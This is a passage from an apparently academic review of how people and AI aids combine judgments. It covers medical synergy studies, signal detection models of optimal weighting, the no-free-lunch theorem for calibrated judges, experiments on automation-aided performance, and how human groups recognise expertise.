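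The last bracket, which is the same in both lines, covers cases in which the person and the machine agreed but the final decision differed from their shared answer. (With only two possible answers, two wrong judges must have given the same one.) If the pair never departs from a shared answer, this bracket is zero. The pair then beats the machine exactly when 101 is more common than 010, which means that overriding the machine is right more often than wrong. It beats the person exactly when 011 is more common than 100, which means that overriding the person is right more often than wrong. Synergy requires both conditions, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction.

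If the machine is the better judge, only the first condition needs checking, because a pair that beats its better member also beats the other. If the pair sometimes departs from answers its members share, the last bracket must be included again. It can raise or lower the pair's performance, and good overrides may or may not outweigh a loss. These results don't assume independent errors or any theory of how clinicians think.

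In the knee MRI study, 12 radiologists made 1,548 readings. They scored 0.76 alone, the machine scored 0.80, and the pair scored 0.77. The radiologists overrode the machine 440 times and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. When they deferred to it, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times. They rarely departed from an answer they shared with the machine, doing so once for the better and 11 times for the worse. The pair therefore made 15 more correct readings than the radiologists alone, (46 − 21) + (1 − 11), so there was augmentation. It made 46 fewer than the machine alone, (202 − 238) + (1 − 11), so there was no synergy.

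The 21 endoscopists in the colorectal study made 10,580 decisions diagnosing lesions from video clips. Alone, they were correct on 77% of decisions and the machine on 73%, while the pair was correct on 80%. When the two disagreed, the endoscopists were right to override the machine 954 times and wrong 251 times, and they were right to accept its answer 827 times and wrong 540 times. When the two agreed, the endoscopists still changed their answer 418 times, correcting an error in 245 cases and introducing one in 173. The pair therefore had synergy, making 775 more correct decisions than the machine alone and 359 more than the endoscopists alone. Always choosing the correct answer when at least one member had it would have raised the pair's accuracy to 87%.

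### The dominance trap

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, which covered colorectal endoscopy, spinal X-rays and rating the activity of ulcerative colitis. There was no synergy in the studies of knee MRI, electrocardiograms, and endoscopy for bleeding risk and for small-bowel inflammation. In all four of these, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides were wrong more often than right. The small-bowel study came close to synergy, with 336 correct overrides and 350 incorrect ones.

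Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a machine with a strong advantage can prevent synergy by weakening people's ability or willingness to correct it. People then fail to recognise what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man will go to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better.

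The counts support only part of this account. In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, although Campagner and colleagues describe users who rely too much on the machine, leaving fewer chances for human correction. The radiologists would have scored higher if they had accepted the machine's answer more often. They had plenty of chances to correct it, but mostly overrode it when it was right.

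Arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. On a question with two answers, the better judge is by definition right in most disagreements, so a person who overrides a better machine at random will usually be wrong. The radiologists' own answer was right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they stuck to it, so their choice of when to insist was hardly better than chance. The endoscopists' own answer was right in 58% of all disagreements and in 79% of those where they stuck to it, which shows skill in telling whether to believe themselves or the machine.

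The seven studies cannot show whether a strong machine causes people to lose that skill. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis was not a controlled test of the theory. The studies differed in medical specialty, clinicians and machine. Five of the seven used a simulated machine, and the two that used a real one were both among the three successes. People may also improve just by looking at a case twice. In the ulcerative colitis study, more than half of the pair's small gain over the clinicians alone came from cases in which the clinicians changed an answer that the machine had confirmed. The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain, about nine points, but it was based on 288 decisions about 12 images.

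### Law, unequal errors and time

Suppose the law requires a radiologist to make every diagnosis. The hospital can then choose only between radiologists with the MRI machine and radiologists without it, so augmentation is the standard to use. On the counts above, the machine is worth having, though only just. The missing synergy still matters, because those 46 readings are an estimate of the accuracy the hospital loses by having radiologists decide as they now do. It may be able to recover some of them lawfully, for instance by asking radiologists to follow the machine unless they can name a reason not to. The statistical ideal is also still a legitimate target, since it limits what the decision can be based on, not who makes it.

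Whether an aid improves a doctor's performance can depend on how bad each type of error is. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. Alone, the doctor misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms. With the aid, the doctor misses 20 and raises 50. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, so the aid appears to augment the doctor when all errors count equally. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, however, the total loss rises from 190 to 250. The aid does harm whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

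Something similar happened in Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged detailed plans by AI agents. Assistance made them more accurate on safe plans, but on unsafe plans their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and to 84.9% with another. For anyone whose job is to catch unsafe plans, the gain on safe plans probably doesn't make up for that loss.

All three standards can account for the fact that some errors are worse than others if L includes this difference, as it does in Amin and colleagues' definition. Campagner and colleagues' rule about overrides counts all errors equally. A radiologist who overrules the machine's all-clear ten times and finds one cancer has been wrong nine times, but may well have reduced the pair's loss.

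Time is harder to fit in, because it is not an error. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggest subtracting it:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

Here Δ is how much lower the pair's loss is than its better member's, c is the time or money the collaboration takes, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of c that an institution would accept. In the colorectal study, the pair made one more correct diagnosis than the endoscopists alone for about every 29 decisions. If consulting the machine added a minute to each decision, each extra correct diagnosis would take about half an hour of a specialist's time. Hospitals would disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that a gain was worth the time or money to state and justify the λ they used.

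Their example is a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software to compare short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She and the software usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly. But she has to document every extra check well enough to withstand cross-examination, which delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory welcomes synergy when it takes little extra work, but does not aim for it. The opposite case is also common. An aid that halves the time per case and leaves accuracy unchanged fails all the accuracy standards except perhaps the ideal, but many employers would still want it.

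### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues think that synergy should not be the gold standard for pairs. They object that it has little theory behind it and that researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it cannot help a doctor decide whom to believe about today's patient. Synergy is also purely relative, so two very poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that a good average may hide worse results for some groups of patients, and that synergy does not account for the size of the gain or what it took to achieve.

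They propose treating a record of synergy as evidence that a decision process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers in the kind of case at hand. In their view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor and a machine if the process that produced it is reliable. Other evidence of reliability includes proper validation, sensible handling of uncertainty, staff training, and monitoring after software updates. Synergy isn't necessary for reliability, because a doctor who always deferred to a perfect machine would be part of a very reliable process but couldn't improve on the machine. It isn't sufficient either, as the two hopeless judges show.

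The criticisms are mostly sound, but the proposal has its own weakness. A patient wants to know how often the pair is right. If the pair is right 95% of the time, it matters little to the patient whether the machine alone would have been right 90% or 96% of the time. Synergy is better evidence of whether both members contribute enough to justify including them, which matters to the hospital.

Shi and colleagues disagree and call complementarity "an important and feasible engineering target" for the oversight of AI. Their case is strongest when neither member of the pair is good enough alone, as in their study, where people and the model each got more than a third of the questions wrong. Their own results make feasibility more doubtful. When they showed people three candidate answers from the model, people's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

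Engineers can aim for synergy, but Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require it, because institutions would then work towards a relative, yes-or-no measure and neglect the reliability of the whole process. Because the measure is relative, a hospital that had to demonstrate synergy could comply by buying a less accurate machine.

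## Weighing and combining two judgments

If the screener and the aid report only verdicts, no way of combining them beats the aid alone. The mathematics of voting explains why.

### Bare votes

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, asked how a group should count its votes when some members are better judges than others. Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely in advance, and the members err independently. A member who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for the right answer as for the wrong one, so each vote multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by that amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The group therefore does best if it gives each member the weight

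$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and adopts the answer with the greater total weight.

A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but its influence on the decision also depends on the other members' weights. Suppose three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third member outweighs the other two combined and should decide every case, which gives 70% accuracy, against 67% for a majority vote. If the weakest member improves to 65%, that member's weight rises to 0.62. Any two members then outweigh the third, so a simple majority vote is best, with 72% accuracy.

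Weak members can also be useful as tie-breakers. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best members decide gives 90%, and an equal vote gives 87.7%. The weighted vote gives 92.7%, because the two strong members prevail when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

When two voters disagree, there is no third to break the tie, so the one with the larger weight decides. The aid's weight is 2.59 and the screener's is 0.80, so the screener's vote never changes the result. It would take four such screeners, unanimous and independent, to outvote the aid. For two voters, the best fixed rule is always to follow the more accurate one. This holds even when their errors are correlated, because the more accurate voter is still right in most disagreements.

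Treating the screener and the aid as equals is worse. Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) point out in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* that when two people vote and settle disagreements by coin toss, they do exactly as well as if they had let one of them, picked at random, decide. With this rule, the screener and the aid would be right on 81% of bags.

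The rule assumes that each voter is equally accurate on both kinds of case. That assumption fails for two detectors that never raise a false alarm but each catch only half the bombs, independently. Flagging every bag that either one flags would catch three-quarters of the bombs, more than either detector catches alone. When the assumption holds, a gain requires more information than the two votes. The members might report their confidence, so that a screener who is sure can overrule an aid that is nearly undecided. Or somebody might know something relevant about the case, such as that the aid does badly on bags containing laptops.

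### The no-free-lunch theorem

Knowing how confident each judge is does not guarantee a good joint decision, even when both judges are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, among all the bags to which the judge gives an 80% chance of being dangerous, 80% are dangerous, and likewise for every other percentage. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by two or more calibrated judges into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that every such rule will in some circumstances do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

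An invented set of 100 bags shows how this can happen to a sensible-looking rule.

| Screener's probability of danger | Aid's probability of danger | Bags | Actually dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both judges are calibrated. Of the 50 bags to which the screener gives an 80% chance of danger, 40 are dangerous, and of the other 50, to which the screener gives a 40% chance, 20 are dangerous. The same figures hold for the aid. Each judge alone would be right about 70 of the 100 bags. If the pair follows whichever judge is more confident, an 80% chance of danger outweighs a 40% chance, which amounts to only 60% confidence that the bag is harmless. The pair therefore flags all 20 bags on which the judges disagree. All 20 are harmless, so the pair is right about only 60 bags. Averaging the two probabilities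 gives the same result, because the average for each disputed bag is a 60% chance of danger.

The screener's "80%" was accurate across all the bags given that rating, but not across those on which the aid disagreed. Peng and colleagues' proof constructs a similar case for any rule that sometimes departs from a single judge. The one exception is when a judge is certain. A calibrated judge who says 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks, so it is safe to follow that judge, but even 95% isn't enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This depends on the second party being right whenever it feels certain, which is hard for most people.

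The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often real pairs meet such patterns. One way to avoid them is to have independent judgments, which is why majority votes work in Condorcet's jury theorem. The other is to learn from records of what both judges thought and what turned out to be true. Anyone with such records for the 100 bags would pass every disputed bag and judge 80 correctly. Peng and colleagues note that the usual arrangement, in which a person sees a machine's probability and then decides, ensures neither independence nor this kind of learning.

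Shapley and Grofman had found something similar in votes. In one of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60% of the time, and a majority vote is right 81% of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong, because one voter always is, so a group that follows the majority when the vote is split and reverses unanimous votes is right 82% of the time.

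### Adding up graded evidence

Signal detection theory allows an exact calculation of what a pair can gain when its members' evidence is independent. The optimal-weighting model, which goes back to Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, has each judge report the strength of the evidence as a number. Measure both numbers in standard deviations from the neutral point, and write d₁ and d₂ for the judges' sensitivities. If the pair multiplies the numbers by weights a₁ and a₂ and adds them, the averages for dangerous and harmless bags lie a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ apart. The standard deviation of the sum is √(a₁² + a₂²). The pair's sensitivity is therefore

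$$d'_{\text{pair}} = \frac{a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}$$

This is greatest when each weight is proportional to that judge's sensitivity, and it then equals

$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$$

A pair may not know who is better, and may simply count both reports equally. Sorkin, Hays and West analysed this rule in 2001. Setting a₁ = a₂ gives

$$d'_{\text{equal}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

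For two judges of equal ability, both formulas give the same result, and the gain is substantial. Two judges with a d′ of 1 are each right 69% of the time, and together they reach a d′ of 1.41, or 76%. For the screener with a d′ of 1 and the aid with a d′ of 3, ideal weighting gives a d′ of only 3.16, and equal weighting gives 2.83, which is worse than the aid alone. Accuracy is 94.3% with ideal weighting, 93.3% for the aid alone and 92.1% with equal weighting. Compared with using the aid alone, the pair can therefore gain at most about one correct decision per hundred bags, and equal weighting loses slightly more than that.

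Equal weighting beats the stronger judge only if (d₁ + d₂)/√2 is greater than d₂, which rearranges to

$$d_1 > (\sqrt{2} - 1)\,d_2 \approx 0.41\,d_2$$

The weaker judge's sensitivity must be more than about 41% of the stronger judge's. A partner for the aid would need a d′ of at least 1.24, or about 73% accuracy, so the screener falls just short.

When two judges disagree, adding their numbers with equal weights has the same result as following whichever number is further from neutral. Migdał and colleagues use this to model people who can tell how sure they feel about a case but don't know how good they are in general. This model best fitted the 2010 experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people compared faint visual patterns. But a poor judge can feel just as sure as a good one. If each judge instead reports calibrated odds, no further weighting is needed, because in this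 model the logarithm of the odds is the evidence multiplied by the judge's own sensitivity. Following the more confident judge is then the ideal rule. It failed on the 100 bags only because the judges' opinions of them were not independent.

### Correlated evidence

A person and a machine that look at the same X-ray will often be misled by the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between their evidence among bags of the same kind. The ideal becomes

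$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Two equally good judges with a d′ of 2 are each right 84% of the time. Together they can reach 92% if their evidence is independent, but only 88% if it has a correlation of 0.5. For the screener and the aid, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the ideal combined d′ from 3.16 to 3.03. At a correlation of one third, it falls to 3.00, which is the aid's d′ alone, so the screener's judgment adds nothing.

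In general, the weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, d₁/d₂. At higher correlations the formula produces a gain again, because the ideal weight for the weaker judge becomes negative. The screener's evidence then serves mainly as a measure of the noise that both judges share, and subtracting it removes some of that noise from the aid's evidence. In practice, this would mean treating the screener's suspicion as a reason to pass the bag. Few airports would accept that, and it would work only for someone who knew the correlation accurately.

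### Advice as a shift of the criterion

Many aids give only a verdict, while the person can judge how strong the evidence is. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, also known as the contingent cutoff model, which describes how to combine the two. The person adjusts their decision criterion according to the aid's verdict. After an alarm, they lower it, so that mild suspicion is enough to flag a bag. They raise it after an all-clear and flag a bag only on strong evidence.

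The ideal size of the shift follows from how believable the verdict is. Landy's formula for the best criterion still applies, but the share of dangerous bags is now replaced by P, the probability that the bag is dangerous given what the aid has indicated. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion, measured from the neutral point, is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-P}{P}$$

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity. Suppose half of all bags are dangerous. After an alarm from the 93% aid, P is 0.93. A person with a d′ of 2 should then lower the criterion by 1.32 standard deviations, and should raise it by the same amount after an all-clear. This brings the pair to a d′ of 3.27 and an accuracy of 94.9%. The screener with a d′ of 1 should shift twice as far, by 2.64, which means obeying the aid almost every time. The pair would gain about three correct decisions in 10,000 over the aid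 alone.

A verdict therefore leaves the pair with less to work with than graded evidence would, since the ideal for members with d′ values of 2 and 3 is 3.61 if both report in full. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, give the exact formulas in their *Online Supplement 1*, together with an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for aids whose own criterion suits the pair:

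$$d'_{\text{pair}} \approx \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 0.3\,d_1 d_2}$$

### Seven models and a 93% reliable aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments, with 113 adults in total, on how close people come to these benchmarks. Participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral. They had to name the dominant colour in images of random blue and orange dots, where each dot had a 52% chance of being that colour. After practice, they judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The instructions told them that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned the correct answer after every image. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. In one of those two, participants won or lost five points on each image.

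The aid's evidence came from a random number generator, so its errors did not depend on how an image looked. This guaranteed the independence that the formulas require. Participants working alone had a d′ of about 2. The table gives each model's prediction for such a person using this aid, and the average gap between predicted and actual performance across all three experiments.

| Model | How the pair decides | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus actual d′ |
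|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both members' evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.61 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds both members' evidence with equal weights | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Person shifts the criterion by the best amount after each verdict | 3.27 | +0.69 |
| Either member | Answers "orange" if either member does | 3.09 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive member | 3.00 | +0.29 |
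| Probability matching | Person defers to the aid at random, 93% of the time | 2.90 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements by tossing a coin | 2.42 | −0.27 |

(The "either member" rule looks better here than it is. It has a higher d′ than the aid but leans so heavily towards one answer that it would be right only about 89% of the time.)

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average and their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have done better by copying its judgment every time. Their performance fell between the predictions of the two least efficient models, probability matching and the coin flip, and was closer to probability matching.

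Participants who saw the strength numbers did no better than those who saw only a colour, although the numbers made a much higher score possible. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that the arithmetic was too hard, because even giving equal weight to the aid's judgment and one's own would have come close to the ideal. Participants could also have followed a crude rule of accepting the aid's answer when its number was high and otherwise using their own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the numbers to save effort.

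A model in which people defer to the aid 93% of the time matches their score but not their pattern of answers. If they had deferred that often, their answers would have leaned towards the aid's verdicts far more than they did. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted more flexible models to the individual decisions, and two fitted about equally well. In one, people resolve disagreements by deferring at random, each person at their own rate. To fit the data, those rates had to be spread evenly from never to always. In the other, people use a contingent criterion but move it too little. The ideal shift averaged 1.19 in each direction, while the estimated shifts were 0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other.

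Bartlett and McCarley prefer the second explanation because it seems unlikely that people share no common tendency. It also fits an older finding, sometimes called "sluggish beta", that people adjust their criteria too little when the frequency of signals or the cost of errors changes. The two explanations differ in how confidence should affect decisions to overrule the aid. Someone who adjusts their criterion too little overrules the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random is as likely to overrule it on a hunch as when nearly certain.

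Bartlett and McCarley estimated that participants shifted their criterion by half the right amount on average. For a person with a d′ of 2, shifts that small would cut the pair's accuracy from 94.9% to about 92%. The real participants were less accurate than that, at about 90%, probably in part because some of them shifted much less than the average.

### Other aids, displays and tasks

If people always give an aid too little weight, the fault should matter most when the aid is good. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested this with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. All but the 60% aid improved people's performance, yet people came close to the ideal with that aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid. The formulas show why. A 60% reliable aid has a d′ of about 0.5, and adding it to a person with a d′ of 2 can raise the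 pair only to 2.06, so a person who ignores it does almost as well as the ideal. A 96% reliable aid has a d′ of 3.5 and could raise the pair to about 4.0. Near-ideal performance with a poor aid therefore doesn't show that people are using it skilfully. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that the best strategy gets closer to ignoring the aid as its reliability falls.

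Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 127 participants, each assigned to one level of aid reliability and one level of task difficulty. Performance fell furthest below the ideal with the most reliable aid, and also on the hardest task.

In the 2017 experiments in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making*, the aid might judge an image "Orange 2.14". Most people don't know what 2.14 means, which may have made the advice hard to use. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) therefore tested other displays in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, using a 93% reliable aid in three further experiments. They expressed the aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and then in words, with or without a visual scale. Performance was about equally poor with all of them. Showing the aid's reasoning may work better. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024)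 found that people used an aid more accurately when it showed more of the reasoning behind its advice, perhaps because reasons help a person judge when to doubt the aid in a way that a confidence rating doesn't.

Tasks more realistic than sorting coloured dots have produced no better results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, helped by an aid that was 93% reliable and gave its verdict in words. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants were about what the target looked like, and how common knives were. In all three, participants' performance was closest to the coin flip, so they used the aid even less well than people had with the dots.

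Carragher and Hancock ran five preregistered experiments on face matching, the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. People helped by an automated face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that performance was again closest to the least efficient models.

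Most participants in such experiments are not professionals, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists also failed to get the full benefit of AI predictions, which did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. McCarley reports that pairs of people combine their judgments considerably more efficiently than a person with an aid does, so the problem is not simply a general inability to combine opinions. A failure to see which member of the team is the better judge could explain some of the difference.

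### Leaving the combination to software

If people are poor at combining judgments, software could do it for them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears and boats. They distorted each photograph to four different degrees, making 4,800 images. Five image-recognition networks and 145 people classified these images. The people made 28,997 classifications, each with low, medium or high confidence, without seeing the networks' answers. A statistical model learned from images with known answers how accurate the human and machine judges were, how they expressed confidence and how closely their evidence was correlated. It then combined two judges' answers to new images.

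The estimated correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This lower correlation is the main reason for pairing a person with a machine, because a less accurate partner that makes different mistakes can help more than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues found cases in which adding a less accurate network to a person helped more than adding a second person. They call it complementarity when a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a different test from synergy.

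Complementarity appeared only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. In Steyvers and colleagues' theory, as in the formula for correlated evidence, more correlation stops being harmful once it exceeds the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. With a correlation of 0.4, a judge with 40% of the partner's sensitivity would add nothing. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that machine advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, which is the opposite of what one wants from a machine meant to imitate human vision.

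They also measured how much including confidence improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, combining answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. When the model also learned which objects each type of judge tended to confuse, accuracy reached 74.8%.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces this elaborate model with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes. Each judge's answer counts for or against an option in proportion to the judge's confidence, and the regression learns from past cases how much weight to give each judge. The regression takes seconds to run and performed better than the older model. On the distorted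 photographs, however, removing the confidence ratings made no difference to mixed teams. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to networks that gave high probabilities to nearly everything. Whether confidence is useful on these images therefore seems to depend on how one combines it.

Confidence mattered more in their other test, on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was genuine, and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. Human experts and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick the genuine one. Each model's choice was the abstract whose wording it scored as more predictable, and the gap between the two scores served as its confidence. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human to any team of models improved the team. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

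Yáñez and colleagues chose test cases on which humans and models were close, because a much better partner can leave a human with nothing to contribute. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models are far more capable. The formula for independent judges gives an idea of how quickly the human's contribution shrinks as the machine improves. With ideal weighting, a person with a d′ of 1 adds about ten correct decisions per thousand to a machine with a d′ of 3, but fewer than one per thousand to a machine with a d′ of 5.

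## Recognising the better judge in human groups

Software can learn from a record of past cases how much weight each judge deserves. People in a meeting seldom have such a record, so they have to work out who is the better judge from what they see and hear of one another.

A group recognises expertise when its members can tell who the expert is. This is easy to confuse with having an expert, with trust and with influence. Suppose three loan officers predict which firms will go bankrupt, and the newest is the best at it. The group has an expert from the newcomer's first day, but it recognises that expertise only once the others can say who the expert is. Even then, they may trust someone else more, because trust is a willingness to rely on a person and can come from honesty or long acquaintance as well as skill. Influence is how far a member moves the group's decision. If the branch manager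 is also in the group, the manager may decide every case even though everyone knows the newcomer is better, in which case the group has recognised its expertise but isn't using it.

Researchers test group members alone to find the expert. To measure recognition, they ask members to rank one another and compare the rankings with the test scores. They measure trust with questionnaires. They often measure influence by how close the group's answer is to the one each member gave in private. This method overstates experts' influence, because a group that finds the right answer without help from its best member will still end up close to that member's answer.

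### Early experiments on recognition

In the NASA moon exercise, people imagine that they have crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 pieces of equipment by their value for survival. Their score depends on how close they come to a ranking by NASA's own specialists. Bottger's *Group composition and performance* reports four studies in which 400 people did the exercise alone or in one of 70 groups. Members' impressions of who had been influential depended mainly on who had talked most, while actual influence depended mainly on expertise, so groups drew on their better members without quite noticing whom they were following. But groups weighted their members' opinions in the best way only if members talked in proportion to their expertise.

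In 1987 Libby, Trotman and Zimmer gave groups of three a task much like that of the loan officers. They drew up financial profiles of 39 land developers listed on the Sydney Stock Exchange in the 1970s, 12 of which had failed, and asked which would fail. On average, groups that discussed the firms did about as well as majority votes without discussion. Libby and colleagues argued that discussion should outperform majority voting when members differ a good deal in expertise and can tell who is best.

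The arithmetic supports the first condition. If two members are right 60% of the time, the third is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 67% of the time. A group that recognised its best member and always followed that person would therefore lose two percentage points. If the third member is right 85% of the time, the vote is right 77% of the time, and the group would gain eight points by recognising and following that member.

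In *Individual Versus Group Performance in Financial Decision Making*, Iselin (1987) doubted that groups follow their experts at all. Libby and colleagues had identified experts with a single test, so some of the experts might have been lucky. Iselin gave 360 people with administrative experience two tests, one with four firms and one with six, and then put two-thirds of them into groups of three. Some groups had one expert and two novices, while others had three experts or three novices. Everyone then judged the same six firms again. The groups scored an average of 3.97 out of six, up from 3.81 when their members' earlier individual answers were combined by majority vote. Scores rose about as much among people who repeated the task alone and whose votes Iselin combined afterwards. Iselin detected no benefit from having one expert in a group.

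Two tests may not have been enough to find real experts either. Scores on the ten firms ranged from 3 to 10, which Iselin took as a reasonably broad range of expertise, and two people got all ten right. But if 360 equally able people each had a 60% chance of being right about each firm, luck alone would give a similar range and about two perfect scores. Many of Iselin's experts may have been no better than the novices, in which case there was little expertise to recognise.

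Group members who try to learn from results have the same problem. Suppose one colleague is right 75% of the time and another 65% of the time. After ten cases, the better one has only a 60% chance of being ahead and a 23% chance of being behind. It takes about 100 cases for the better one's chance of being ahead to reach 93%.

Littlepage, Robison and Reddington (1997) separated the effects of experience with a task from those of experience working together, which people usually gain at the same time. Task experience mainly made group members better at the task, while working together helped them recognise who was good at it. A team of veterans who have just met may therefore have little idea which of them is the most expert.

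Bonner (2000), in *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, lists six conditions for recognising the better judge. Three concern the task, which should be difficult, bring out consistent differences between people, and have answers that members can demonstrate to one another. The other three concern the situation, in which members should have equal status, some experience of the task, and access to information that shows who is good at it. Iselin's bankruptcy task probably did not bring out sufficiently consistent differences between people.

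Bonner tested three-person groups on a code-breaking puzzle called Letters to Numbers. Members solved it once alone, twice together and once more alone. Half the groups saw how each member had scored alone, but this did not improve their judgement of one another's expertise, because groups without the scores already judged it well. The best member had about twice the influence of each of the others. On a yes-or-no question, the log-odds formula for weighting votes would give double weight to someone who is right 84% of the time among colleagues who are right 70% of the time. Bonner's groups did as well as the best of three people working separately.

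In 2002 Bonner, Baumann and Dalal used the game Mastermind, in which players guess a hidden row of coloured pegs and learn after each guess how many colours and positions were right. Groups given accurate information about how members had performed again relied most on their best performer. In 2004 Baumann and Bonner studied how groups' use of their members' expertise is affected by how widely members differ in expertise and by what they expect.

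Information about members' performance barely helped Bonner's groups on a puzzle where a good player soon becomes obvious. It seems to matter more when answers are hard to check. *The Influence of Emergent Expertise on Group Decision Processes* (Social Science Space, 2011) describes an experiment by Tajeddin, Safayeni and colleagues that used such a task. Groups that received feedback gradually recognised who was expert, and that person gained influence.

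In *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, Baumann and Bonner conclude from a later experiment that groups may not need to recognise expertise explicitly to get the benefits of recognition. Groups made a decision about a fictional company. The researchers created an expert in each group by giving one member more information, and varied how many members knew beforehand who the expert was. Once a majority knew, groups discussed information that only one member held much more thoroughly. They weighted information better when a single member knew, and better still when a majority did. Yet members' ratings of one another's expertise showed neither pattern. A person paired with a machine has no majority to win over, but also no better-informed colleague to steer the discussion.

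### Talking time, confidence and status

People cannot see expertise directly. Bunderson and Barton explain in *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* that members have to infer it from things they can see, some of which indicate skill better than others. As a result, groups defer to people who merely seem expert and overlook experts who don't give that impression.

Talking is the most obvious cue, and Littlepage and other colleagues found that group members read talkativeness and confidence as signs of ability. People who know a subject often do have more to say about it, and people are right more often when they feel sure than when they are guessing. But both cues are much less useful for comparing people, because a loud novice can easily be ranked above a quiet specialist. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the subject, adds that members of small groups tend to match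 one another's outward confidence. This further obscures differences in ability, since a hesitant expert and a bold beginner may come to sound about equally sure.

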